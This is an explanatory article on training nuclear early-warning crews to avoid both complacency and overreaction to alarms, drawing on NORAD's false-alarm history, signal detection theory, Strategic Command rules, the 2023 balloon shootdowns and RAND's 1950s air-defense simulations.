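# Training early-warning crews against both complacency and overreaction to alarms

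## What warning crews do and the two ways they can fail

Early-warning crews are the military staff who watch for signs that another country has fired missiles at their own. They work at radar stations, satellite ground stations and command posts, where they read computer analyses of the incoming signals and tell senior officers whether an attack is under way. The United States and Canada have shared a command for this work, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), since 1957, and its crews have never had to report a real nuclear attack.

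A crew that has watched hundreds of alarms come to nothing may become complacent, treating the next one as routine and checking it too little. If that alarm is real, the crew may miss an attack. A crew that expects an attack, perhaps because of a crisis, may overreact, reporting or acting on an alarm more strongly than the evidence supports. Harold Brown, the US secretary of defense, was concerned about both dangers in June 1980, after a failing computer part had made American displays show false attacks three times in two weeks. In a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown gave first priority to preventing irreversible action on inconclusive data. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

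Training has to reduce one failure without increasing the other, which is difficult because the obvious remedies conflict. Crews that learn to doubt their screens will respond more slowly to a real warning, and those that learn to react fast will do so even when a broken circuit causes the alarm.

### From the satellite to the command post

Much of what the public knows about the American system dates from 1979 and 1980, when a series of false alarms led to investigations. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), traces the path of a warning from the sensors, through computers and communication links, to the command posts.

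Satellites detected a launch first, by the infrared glow of the burning rocket motor, which the system compared with the glow of earlier Soviet launches. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, estimated that the system first flagged a launch after about 30 seconds and gave a fuller report, with the probable launch point and direction, a minute and a half later. The Pave Paws radars in Massachusetts and California would then pick up a submarine's missile two to five minutes after launch, and an older line of radars in Alaska, Greenland and England would pick up an intercontinental missile within ten.

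Dual phenomenology means confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket motor in infrared satellite data, but it does not produce a fast-moving object on radar.

Four command posts received the results. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, had one near Omaha, and the Pentagon had the National Military Command Center, with an alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws fed all four posts directly. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results to the other posts. For a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC had two displays of the same event, one directly from the sensors and one processed by NORAD's computers.

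Several NORAD offices responded at once to a possible launch. Marsh describes four of them. A missile warning center called the sensor sites to ask whether their equipment showed the same thing. A space center checked the object against more than 4,000 already in orbit. A solar center reported activity on the sun, and an intelligence center added whatever it knew, such as notice of a Soviet test. Meanwhile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon opened a conference call with NORAD and SAC. NORAD's commander combined the answers and stated high or low confidence that the threat was real. High confidence required more than one family of sensors to agree.

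All this had to happen within minutes. An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine near the coast perhaps 9 to 12. Marsh estimated that the second, confirming detection would come between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, and allowed three minutes to send and carry out an order to retaliate. A president who waited for confirmation would still have 17 to 20 minutes to decide if the missile was intercontinental, but two and a half minutes at best if it came from a submarine, and none if the radar was slow. In October 1979, a White House aide, Colonel William Odom, received a false report of a submarine launch off Oregon. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

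Marsh also estimated how much protection the second sensor adds. Suppose serious false alarms arrive at random, about one a year. The chance that another follows within 27 minutes, the time in which the two could overlap long enough to trigger a launch, is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051. The expected wait for such a coincidence is then at least 19,467 years. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the two alarms are independent. A fault in a computer that handles both kinds of data could produce both at once, and in November 1979 a simulated raid did get into the NORAD computer that processed warning data. The estimate is therefore a good argument for keeping the sensors separate, but a much weaker forecast of how long such a coincidence would take to occur.

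### The conference calls and the workload

The four posts conferred whenever they saw any sign of a threat or merely ambiguous data. In the first and most routine call, the missile display conference, duty officers compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether North America was under threat. If a threat seemed possible, the commander moved to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect forces, such as readying aircraft for takeoff. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, which would have added the president.

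Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 the numbers were 2,159 and 69. That is four or five conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in early 1980. Only four events in the two years went as far as a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit agency, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. But a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that staff kept the alarm from reaching that level, so four looks like the correct count.

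Marsh obtained a longer run of figures from NORAD:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The possible threats add up to 999 in seven years. Six went up a level, and none was an attack.

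The rise is less worrying than it looks. Marsh attributes it to more sensitive sensors, which operators had to keep testing and calibrating, to more Soviet missile tests, and to new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference. Crews held many of the routine conferences because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor and it might produce odd readings, so these were not false alarms. Marsh thought some earlier researchers were wrong to count every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and to predict accidental war from the trend. The raw count still matters for training, because crews went through a great many calls and nearly all of them ended in "no threat".

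No comparable count is public for today's system, according to Hayes (2026). That paper, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, studies a 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, which is now in charge of American nuclear forces. Hayes does cite a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where crews run the warning satellites. In wartime the number may reach hundreds in a day.

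### Why a sensitive sensor gives false alarms

A *false alarm* is a warning of an attack that is not happening. Some come from broken equipment. NORAD spokesmen told the senators' investigators that a computer or communications device might send out false information two or three times a year. Others occur when all the equipment is working. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands for troop training, and the early track of one suggested that it could hit the United States.

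A *miss* is a real attack that a crew does not report, or reports too late. American crews have no nuclear example, but the 2011 rulebook has a name for the equivalent in theater warning, which covers shorter-range missiles fired at forces abroad. If a launch meets the criteria for release and the operator does not release it, that is a "mission failure". Lateness counts too. On Marsh's timeline, a crew that holds back its report of a submarine missile until the radar confirms it at nine and a half minutes has reported a real attack and still left the president no time to decide. (Marsh labels a miss a Type I error and a false alarm a Type II error. Most statisticians, who start from the assumption that nothing is happening, would use the labels the other way round.)

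Engineers cannot eliminate missed launches without adding false alarms, or the reverse. If every flash of heat seen by an infrared satellite were scored by how closely it resembles a known missile, launches would mostly score high, and solar glare and the aurora would mostly score low. But the ranges would overlap, since a launch under thick cloud may look faint and an unusual reflection may look very like a rocket. A cut-off low enough to catch the faintest launch would also let some reflections through. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem", and thirty years later the Strategic Command rulebook still described the rate of anomalous reports as something operators can adjust but never eliminate.

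Crews also have a cut-off, the *reporting threshold*, which is the strength of evidence at which they declare an attack. The 2011 rulebook sets different thresholds for different jobs. Theater crews give what it calls "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports, because the missiles arrive so soon and the troops need only take cover. Warning of an attack on the United States must be "unambiguous". Hayes considers this second requirement misleading, if not delusional, because information in a real crisis is normally degraded. The objection has force because an instruction to report only unambiguous attacks gives a crew no guidance on what to do with an ambiguous one.

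The threshold can also vary with the action. SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines even on data it knew to be ambiguous. Brown (1980) explained in *False Missile Alerts*, another memorandum to Carter, that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to raise their readiness on any indication of attack, however unlikely, or risk losing them on the ground. Launching a missile required far stronger evidence because, unlike starting an engine, it could not be reversed. Reacting to a false alarm is therefore not always an overreaction. Hart and Goldwater judged the order to start engines prudent, although there was no attack.

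In signal detection theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, *sensitivity* means how well an observer tells real events from false ones, wherever the observer sets the threshold. Engineers use the word differently, to describe a detector's ability to respond to faint signals. Moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, while better sensitivity can reduce both. After the June 1980 alarms, the command posts began to keep special voice circuits open at all times so that each crew could immediately ask the others what their displays showed. The circuits gave the crews a faster way to tell a fault at one post from an event that all of them could see, without making them bolder or more cautious.

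The *base rate*, which is how often the event warned of occurs at all, also affects how likely an alarm is to be real before a crew has looked at it. A duty officer at the end of 1983 could look back on 999 possible threats and no attacks, and conclude that the next one was almost certainly nothing. That conclusion would be reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable on the morning of a real attack, so complacency can grow out of sound experience. Even if each threat had been an independent trial with the same odds, 999 without an attack would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a thousand, and in a crisis the odds would change. Marsh worried that operators might hesitate when a surprise attack came, because such an attack is so hard to imagine in peacetime.

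### Believing the display

*Automation bias* means following a computer's output despite available evidence that contradicts it, or failing to act on such evidence because the computer gave no prompt. A duty officer at SAC would show it by accepting NORAD's processed count of incoming missiles while the direct sensor display on the same board showed none. An officer would also show it by seeing launches on the sensor display and doing nothing because NORAD's count still read zero.

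In June 1980 the duty officers noticed the contradiction and, by Brown's account, suspected a false alarm from the beginning, but SAC's standing instruction required them to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. SAC then changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare the sensors' own data with NORAD's before giving the order. The new rule is a modest example of *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a source as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Calibrated trust can still be high. Such computer errors happened only two or three times a year, so an officer who always disbelieved NORAD's display would have been wrong nearly every day.

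An official who consults a language model in a crisis is in a similar position. When the official asks whether a rival's troop movements mean war, the model gives a finished assessment, just as NORAD's computer gave a finished count. If the model's answers have been good for months, the official may stop checking them and fail to catch one that wrongly reports nothing unusual. An official who already fears an attack may act on a fluent but mistaken warning. The SAC officer had the raw sensor data on the same board, but the official may have to ask for the evidence and have only minutes to read it.

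## How much evidence a crew should demand before reporting an attack

An instructor needs a standard for judging whether a crew reported an attack too soon or too late. Signal detection theory offers one, the reporting threshold that does the least harm on average, given how likely an attack is and how bad each kind of error would be. Nobody can estimate either very precisely for nuclear war, but the formula is still useful because it shows which facts should change a crew's threshold and roughly by how much.

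### The formula

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: the probability of seeing it during an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it when there is no attack. A warning light that comes on equally often in both cases has a ratio of 1 and is worthless. The crew does best to report when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no attack})} \;>\; \frac{P(\text{no attack})}{P(\text{attack})} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}} - C_{\text{correct silence}}}{C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{correct report}}}$$

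where $P$ stands for a probability and $C$ for the cost of an outcome.

The first term on the right is the odds against an attack before the evidence came in. It expresses the base rate as odds, so if one event in a thousand is an attack, the odds against are 999 to 1.

The other term compares the net harm of a false alarm with the net harm of a miss. For a false alarm, this is the harm done by reporting an attack that is not happening, minus the harm of correctly reporting nothing, which is usually close to zero. For a miss, it is the harm of an unreported attack, minus the harm the attack would do even if the crew reported it. This second subtraction matters a great deal because a nuclear attack is a catastrophe with or without warning. The net harm of a miss is therefore only what a warning could have prevented, such as the loss of bombers that would have taken off in time, and it is zero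 if the report would have come too late for anyone to use.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Reporting does less expected harm than not reporting when those new odds, multiplied by the net harm of a miss, exceed the net harm of a false alarm. Rearranging the terms gives the formula.

Most of the literature on this formula concerns medical tests. *Finding the Optimal Threshold*, a statistics paper, derives the same expression as a slope on the ROC curve, a graph of the share of real cases that a test detects against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Where the curve is steep, a test that allows a few more false positives detects many more real cases. The best threshold is the point where the slope has fallen to the value on the right of the formula. An appendix to the National Academies' *Assessment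 of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) gives an example in which finding a slow-growing cancer early adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, one tenth as much. If one person in a hundred had the disease, doctors should act on any result at least 9.9 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one.

People apply a threshold whether or not they calculate it. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and drives instead of cycling if it looks like rain. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling in a downpour is a miss. A warning crew with no stated threshold will also apply one, and its officers may not know what it is.

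Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how far scientists should let values affect their standards of proof, conclude from the theory that nobody can place a threshold without information on the base rate. A crew therefore can't justify reporting an attack on weak evidence just because missing one would be terrible. A false report might be terrible too, and there are far more opportunities to make one.

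### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000 before any sensor responds, and that a sensor signals an attack in 95% of real attacks and 0.1% of non-attacks. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950.

Out of a thousand attacks and a billion non-attacks, the sensor would confirm 950 of the attacks and a million of the non-attacks, so after one confirmation the odds of an attack are still only about 1 to 1,050. A second sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, would confirm about 902 of those 950 attacks and only 1,000 of the million non-attacks. The probability of an attack is then 902 out of 1,902, or about 47%. This increase from about 0.1% to 47% is the argument for dual phenomenology.

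If the odds of an attack before any sensor responds are 1 to 1,000, as they might be in a crisis, a single confirmation raises the probability of an attack to about 49%. Believing that there is a crisis therefore raises the probability slightly more than an extra sensor would, although that belief is the officers' judgment and not a measurement. Experience cannot settle which starting odds are right, because NORAD's 999 possible threats between 1977 and 1983, none of which was an attack, are compatible with either figure.

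This reasoning depends on the sensors failing independently. Two displays fed by the same faulty computer count as one, because both show any missile the computer reports, whether or not it is real. Once the crew has seen one display, the other has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,050 however many of the computer's displays show a missile. The false attack warnings of June 1980, which Hart and Goldwater investigated, came from one such computer.

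Partial dependence between sensors weakens the evidence from a second confirmation nearly as much as full dependence does. Suppose the two sensors are separate, but one in a hundred of the first sensor's false confirmations comes from a fault that also causes a false confirmation from the second. The probability of an attack after two confirmations then falls from 47% to about 8%. If the fault accounts for one in ten, the probability falls below 1%.

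| What the crew has seen | Starting odds 1 to 1,000,000 | Starting odds 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmation | 0.1% | 49% |
| Two displays, one computer | 0.1% | 49% |
| Two sensors, one in ten false confirmations shared | 0.9% | 90% |
| Two sensors, one in a hundred shared | 8% | 99% |
| Two fully independent sensors | 47% | 99.9% |

Requiring confirmation from both an infrared satellite and a radar protects a crew well against false alarms from sunlight and broken circuits, but much less well against mistaking a test for an attack. When the Soviet Union fired missiles for training, both sensors could correctly confirm a launch. Those confirmations were not independent, because the same rocket caused both. To tell a test from an attack, the crew has to look at where the missile is going, how many others there are, and whether anyone announced a test.

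Whether 47% is enough depends on what the report will trigger. Put in terms of odds, the formula justifies acting when the odds of an attack, given all the evidence, exceed the net harm of a false alarm divided by the net harm of a miss. If starting the bombers' engines needlessly did one ten-thousandth as much harm to the country as an attack that caught the bombers on the ground, any odds above 1 to 10,000 would justify the order. A single peacetime confirmation gives odds well above that. If launching missiles by mistake were ten times as bad as failing to launch them under a real attack, a president would need odds above 10 to 1. Two independent confirmations would fall far short of that in peacetime but would give odds of 900 to 1 in a crisis.

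That last result should worry anyone who designs training, because the screens are identical in both cases and only the starting odds differ. An official who overestimates those odds by a factor of a thousand will overestimate the final odds by the same factor. The crisis can also be counted twice. If a radar crew lowers its threshold because war seems near, and NORAD's commander also allows for the crisis when judging the crew's report, the commander will have too much confidence in it. One remedy is for the crew to report only what its sensors show and how reliable they are, and for the commander to account for the crisis.

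### What Strategic Command asks of its crews

American rules do not state the trade-off as a formula. The fullest public version of those rules is Strategic Instruction 534-16, the 2011 rulebook that Hayes analyses. Strategic Command released a redacted copy in 2018 and may have replaced the rulebook since.

The formula supports the rulebook's choice to demand "unambiguous" strategic warning but accept more false reports in theater warning. Theater crews need less evidence because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of soldiers' time, a small harm compared with the deaths a missed attack could cause. They also need less because short-range missiles are far more common in war than nuclear attacks, which raises the starting odds that an attack is real.

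Theater crews can report a launch on limited evidence partly because a better-informed report follows and can correct the first. The site that first detects a launch opens a conference call and states whether it has detected one missile or several, which country is nearest the launch point and, if the theater requires it, which areas are at risk. The Missile Warning Center then checks the event against all the other information it has, gives the troops a worst case and points out any information it knows to be false.

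SI 534-16 defines both kinds of error. A *false report* is a released report of an event that did not meet the release criteria or did not occur. The site must immediately send a cancellation message and repeat the cancellation on the conference call. Failing to release a report of an event that met the criteria is a *mission failure*. These terms suggest that Strategic Command considers a miss the worse error in a theater. The remedies suggest the same, since a crew can cancel a false report but cannot recover the minutes lost to a miss.

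These definitions judge operators by whether they apply the criteria correctly, even when the criteria lead to the wrong answer. Under a literal reading, an operator who reports a real launch that is too faint to meet the criteria has made a false report. That is sensible if the criteria are good, because it stops each operator from inventing a private threshold. A perfect record therefore shows that a crew can apply the criteria, but not that the criteria are right.

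Some errors are unrelated to how much evidence a crew demands. An operator may report one missile under two track numbers, so that it looks like two, or may mistake a theater missile for one that belongs in the strategic system. Strategic Command calls identifying the missile type correctly "critical" because the type prompts particular actions at higher levels. A crew could therefore be right that there was a launch and still set off the wrong response.

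In peacetime, theater sites also use *two-action release*, which requires the operator to take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may allow a single action instead. The second action guards against sending a report by accident. Unlike the second person's agreement under the two-person rule, it adds nothing to the likelihood ratio, because the same operator is acting on the same evidence. Dropping the second action therefore saves a little time without changing how much evidence a report requires. But accidental actions are presumably more common among tired and frightened people, so sites lose the safeguard when they are most likely to need it. A site that expects to use single action in a crisis should also practise that way.

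Much in SI 534-16 itself supports Hayes's objection that warning data in a real crisis are rarely unambiguous. It includes a procedure for sensor crews to read out their data by voice if the data lines or the Cheyenne Mountain computers fail. The parts of the system meant to last through a nuclear war are expected to degrade as the war goes on. Even the best coverage rating, green, requires a type of sensor to cover only 75% of the threatened area. A missile that passes through a gap in radar coverage may produce only one confirmation. In the worked example, that would leave the crew with odds of 1 to 1,050 and no way to improve them.

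Strategic Command could answer that it meant "unambiguous" as a goal for the whole system, not as a rule for an individual officer, and that is probably the fairer reading. A directive from the U.S. Space Force (2022) still calls for "reliable, unambiguous, timely, continuous, and accurate" warning data. But an officer who took "unambiguous" literally would need evidence with an infinite likelihood ratio, which no sensor can provide. The goal also conflicts with timeliness, since waiting is often the only way to make a report less ambiguous. An instructor can get more use out of a rule such as "report one confirmed source as possible, and say what would confirm it".

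Hayes also worries that a false theater report could spread. In the 1980s, some experts were reassured that regional commands were only loosely linked, because a mistake in one might not reach the others. Today the same satellites and control station in Colorado serve both theater and strategic warning, and Hayes fears that a regional event could reach the global system within seconds and grow there. Hayes offers no case in which this has happened, and the argument rests on a redacted document from 2011. But if it is even partly right, a false theater report does more harm than sending people to a shelter for a few minutes, and the case for the low theater threshold is weaker than it looks.

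### NORAD's radar filters in 2023

In February 2023, NORAD publicly changed a threshold, though in air defense rather than missile warning. Its radars pick up far more than aircraft, so operators filter out what they do not need. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, described these filters in a briefing recorded in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). "Velocity gates" discard objects below a chosen speed, and other settings filter by altitude. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major general, said in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects and decision to shoot them* that unfiltered data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever does not fit the threats they expect. Such a filter is a threshold set in advance, so operators never weigh the evidence about the objects it removes.

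Radar that filters out slow objects is likely to miss balloons. On 28 January 2023, NORAD's radar detected a large Chinese surveillance balloon near St. Matthew Island, Alaska. NORAD's commander, Gen. Glen VanHerck, had learned of it the day before, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023). He disclosed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command and United States* (2023) that four earlier Chinese balloons had approached or crossed the United States without being detected in real time. The filters may not explain all four misses, since Clancy reports that VanHerck also mentioned gaps in intelligence.

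An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD then adjusted some of its radar velocity gates to detect smaller and slower objects. By 12 February, fighters had shot down three more objects, one each over Alaska, northwest Canada and Lake Huron.

The Lake Huron object shows how thin the evidence could be. Radar detected it over Canada on the afternoon of 11 February. VanHerck sent F-15s, which searched as darkness fell and found nothing, and then the radar operators lost contact. NORAD called it an anomaly. Overnight an intermittent contact appeared near Wisconsin, which VanHerck thought was probably the same object but could not confirm. Fighters reached it the next day. VanHerck judged that it posed no military threat, but a fighter shot it down that afternoon because, officials said, it was flying at about 20,000 feet, where it might endanger airliners,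 and had passed over sensitive military sites, according to the Department of Defense's *Efforts Underway to Recover Object Downed Over Lake Huron*.

Four days later, Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response to Recent Aerial*, said the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He had no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and the military was seeing more of them partly because it had changed its radars. A few weeks later, Air & Space Forces Magazine linked the radar changes to the shootdowns more directly, reporting that NORAD stopped filtering out slow objects and the United States shot down three that were probably harmless.

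Signal detection theory predicts this result when someone lowers a threshold, but the threshold may not have been the only thing that changed. VanHerck mentioned a "heightened alert", so operators' attention had changed along with NORAD's filters. He also believed that the new settings helped NORAD categorize tracks, which would be a gain in sensitivity as well as a lower threshold. And the sensors had detected real objects, so the doubtful step was the decision to shoot down objects classed as unknown.

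Whether that step was an overreaction depends on its downsides, which were modest. Nobody reported injuries, and a stray object at airliner height is a real hazard. At the briefing, a reporter asked why the unknown objects had been brought down so much sooner than a balloon officials knew to be Chinese. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defense for homeland defense, replied that they were much smaller and, unlike the Chinese balloon, flew low enough to endanger civil aircraft. That is a reasonable justification for clearing an air route, but it has little bearing on defending against an attack.

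The filter change probably also lowered the share of radar contacts that were real threats. The old settings showed only objects that moved like aircraft, while the new ones also showed slow objects, most of them harmless. If opening a filter brings in ten times as many contacts but no more threats, the odds against any one contact being a threat rise about tenfold, and by the formula the crew should demand about ten times stronger evidence before acting. The Chinese balloon was a reason to take slow objects more seriously than before, but it was weak evidence about small objects of unknown origin, because it was enormous and intelligence had identified it.

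NORAD changed its filters within days, but fighters had shot down all three objects before Biden asked for "sharper rules" to separate dangerous objects from harmless ones.

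## Building drills from simulated raids

A crew may know how much evidence to demand and still fail to apply the rule when dozens of tracks appear at once. Crews therefore need to practice on simulated attacks. The US Air Force began producing these in large numbers in the 1950s for air-defense crews, who watched radar for Soviet bombers and sent fighters to meet them.

According to Volmar's (2019) dissertation on the history of air-defense computing, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, radar operators in the earliest drills made up a few aircraft tracks at the start of a shift. The rest of the crew practised passing the tracks from station to station, plotting them and working out how to intercept them. Herbert Ray, an officer at the time, recalled that crews soon got bored. The tracks could also fool people outside the drill. Crews in northern Japan once reported imaginary aircraft flying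 toward Soviet territory, and real Soviet fighters took off to patrol the border, apparently because someone was listening to the radio network.

Live exercises with real aircraft held a crew's attention better, but they were expensive, rare and still artificial. An instructor could also feed false signals into a radar scope by hand, but one person could convincingly simulate only two or three aircraft at a time.

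### RAND's four experiments

In 1951 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, set up a laboratory at the back of a pool hall in Santa Monica, California. Its analysts had noticed that when the number of unknown aircraft passed a certain point, a crew began to handle fewer than before. To measure this breakdown, the psychologist John Kennedy and three colleagues built a copy there of an air-defense direction center near Tacoma, Washington, where a crew plotted radar reports by hand and guided fighters toward intruders.

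The radar picture was the hard part to simulate, because the imaginary airspace covered 100,000 square miles and aircraft had to follow plausible routes and disappear behind mountains. RAND used calculating machines to work out several thousand flights in advance and stored them on punched cards. For each session, the experimenters chose some of these flights and printed what each radar would show at half-minute intervals, with a 1 for a possible single aircraft and an 8 for a probable formation. A motor moved the sheets past a lamp inside a wooden box that looked like a radar scope. Eight radars used 1,600 sheets in 100 minutes, according to *The System Builders* (1981), a company history by Baum, a longtime employee. The staff also prepared about eighty teletype messages timed to match.

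RAND ran the simulation four times:

| Run | Dates | Crew | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | February to June 1952 | 28 university students | 54 of four hours, then two of seven |
| Cowboy | January to February 1953 | 40 Air Force personnel | 22 of eight hours |
| Cobra | February 1954 | Air Force crew | Five weeks, on the same plan as Cowboy |
| Cogwheel | June 1954 | 40 Air Force personnel | Two weeks |

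The last two runs, Cobra and Cogwheel, were only partly experiments. Marzocco (1956) explains in *The Story of SDD*, an internal history, that Cobra's main purpose was to train new RAND staff. Cogwheel introduced the method to officers who would soon supervise it in the field. RAND also filmed the Cogwheel crew at work, and Chapman and Weiner (1955) discuss the film in *Cogwheel* as a record of how the crew developed as an organization.

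In Casey, the students did better from the start than the professional crew the researchers had watched in Tacoma, and they handled similar loads with less and less effort. The experimenters finally gave them two much harder seven-hour sessions. The students coped with the first and broke down only in the last hours of the second.

From Cowboy onward, the experimenters raised the load in steps by changing the number and kind of hostile aircraft and the friendly traffic around them. Milton Weiner, a RAND analyst, recalled in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996) that raiders came singly or in groups, high or low, and sometimes tried to hide among friendly aircraft.

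After a session, the crew learned how it had done and discussed what to change. The researchers reviewed the crew as a whole instead of grading individuals, so the discussion stayed on how reports had moved through the room. Crew members became deeply involved. Baum repeats the experimenters' story of an officer who broke a leg stepping off a platform during a simulated attack. The crew was so absorbed in the exercise that the researchers did not find out for ten minutes.

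Chapman, one of the experimenters, reported in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (1957) that the crews had increased the load they could handle "several fold". Chapman credited realistic practice and knowledge of results, meaning that crews found out afterwards what their actions had achieved. No more exact figure is public because security rules kept Cowboy's measurements out of print. Volmar found that later articles printed graphs with no scale on the vertical axis.

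The improvement was probably real, since a military crew repeated what the students had done, but its cause is much less certain. RAND had no comparison crew that practised without feedback or at a constant load, so nobody can say how much the feedback or the changing load contributed. The experimenters suspected that the students worked harder because they were being studied. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's paper on the laboratory, describes another difficulty, which is that the psychologists had to keep intervening in the system they were trying to observe.

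### What the crews learned to ignore

According to Chapman's summary, RAND's crews had also learned to tell important information from unimportant information and to take shortcuts in processing it. They worked this out for themselves, whereas Britain's Royal Air Force had recognized the need long before and given the job of filtering reports to a particular officer or section.

In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and colleagues (1959) compared the crews to organisms adapting to their surroundings. They argued that a complex system performs well only if its managers leave people room to adapt. They also reported that the students had adapted so well that they kept up a highly effective defense while playing word games and doing homework.

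That detail could describe an expert crew or a complacent one. A crew has limited attention, so it must ignore ninety airliners to follow two bombers. But it learns which tracks to ignore from the tracks it has already seen. Suppose that in twenty sessions every aircraft flying at airliner speed along a certain route turns out to be an airliner. The crew will sensibly check that route less often, and its results will improve because it has more time for everything else. If a bomber then flies the same route at the same speed, the crew will notice it late or not at all. The crew's earlier results would not have revealed this risk, because the same habit had been improving them.

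The best protection against careless filtering is to run drills in which it causes the crew to miss a raider. RAND did some of this by hiding raiders in friendly traffic. If an instructor does this only occasionally and varies the routes, the crew can still spend less time on airliners but has to check each one at least briefly.

RAND's staff included some irrelevant and fleeting signals in their library of flights, but they removed tracks that behaved too confusingly, such as those of aircraft that reached unbelievable speeds or flew through mountains. This made the simulated air traffic more convincing, but it gave crews little practice with impossible data, which a broken computer can produce.

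Capacity is also an incomplete measure. A crew that handles three times as many tracks may have found a better way to sort them, or it may be dismissing more of them without looking. To tell which, an instructor has to count how many of the dismissed tracks were hostile. The published accounts of the experiments don't include this count.

Shortcuts are more dangerous in missile warning than they were in air defense. An air-defense crew unsure about an aircraft could send a fighter to look at it, and a wasted flight did little harm. A missile-warning crew can get further evidence only from other sensors and the people it calls, so skipping a call may remove the last check before the report.

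### The System Training Program

In February 1953 the vice commander of the Air Defense Command, Major General Frederic Smith, watched the Cowboy crew and was impressed. By August the command had hired RAND to turn the experiment into the System Training Program, which would train whole crews at their own stations. In October 1954 the Air Force approved the program for about 150 sites. RAND's training division grew so large that it became a separate company, the System Development Corporation.

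To prepare a drill, RAND's staff studied the station's radar coverage, the nearby mountains and the local air traffic, then chose a set of flights. A computer worked out what each radar would detect during a two-hour problem and recorded it on 70-millimeter film. At the station, a machine converted the film into blips on the crew's ordinary radar scopes. Staff with scripts played the people who would have telephoned from elsewhere, and a team recorded what the crew did. The crew discussed the results afterward. By 1956, according to Marzocco, each air division that had the program received two new problems a month.

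Films for neighbouring stations had to agree, so that an aircraft leaving one radar's coverage appeared on the next at the right place and time. A modern missile drill needs the same consistency between satellite and radar detections. Otherwise, an alert crew will recognize the exercise from the mismatch and stop treating the detections as evidence about an attack.

The film could not react to the crew, so a bomber that a fighter had shot down kept flying across the scope. Chapman thought fixed inputs were acceptable for air defense because the crew's actions had little effect on the incoming raid. Fixed inputs suit missile warning even better, since the crew's actions have no effect on a ballistic missile's flight. But everyone the crew might call has to be able to respond. If an operator asks a radar site to check its equipment and the script includes no reply, the drill discourages a question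 that might expose a false alarm.

Using the crew's own equipment made the drill realistic, and operators could switch quickly from the film to live radar. Later, the computers of the SAGE air-defense network could run real operations and an exercise at the same time. Sharing equipment this way risks putting a simulated raid on live displays, as happened at NORAD in 1979.

The Air Force adopted the program before anyone had shown that it worked. Between 1956 and 1958, researchers at three sites compared crews who took part with crews who did not. Two of the three studies found statistically significant improvements on some measures. But Volmar reports that equipment broke down, crew members changed, commanders cut sessions short, and a real air-defense emergency forced the researchers to cancel a follow-up trial. The results are encouraging but too weak to show how much the program helped.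 No trial came close to establishing Weiner's claim, in RAND's anniversary volume, that the program and SAGE would "unquestionably" have saved millions of lives if the Soviet Union had attacked.

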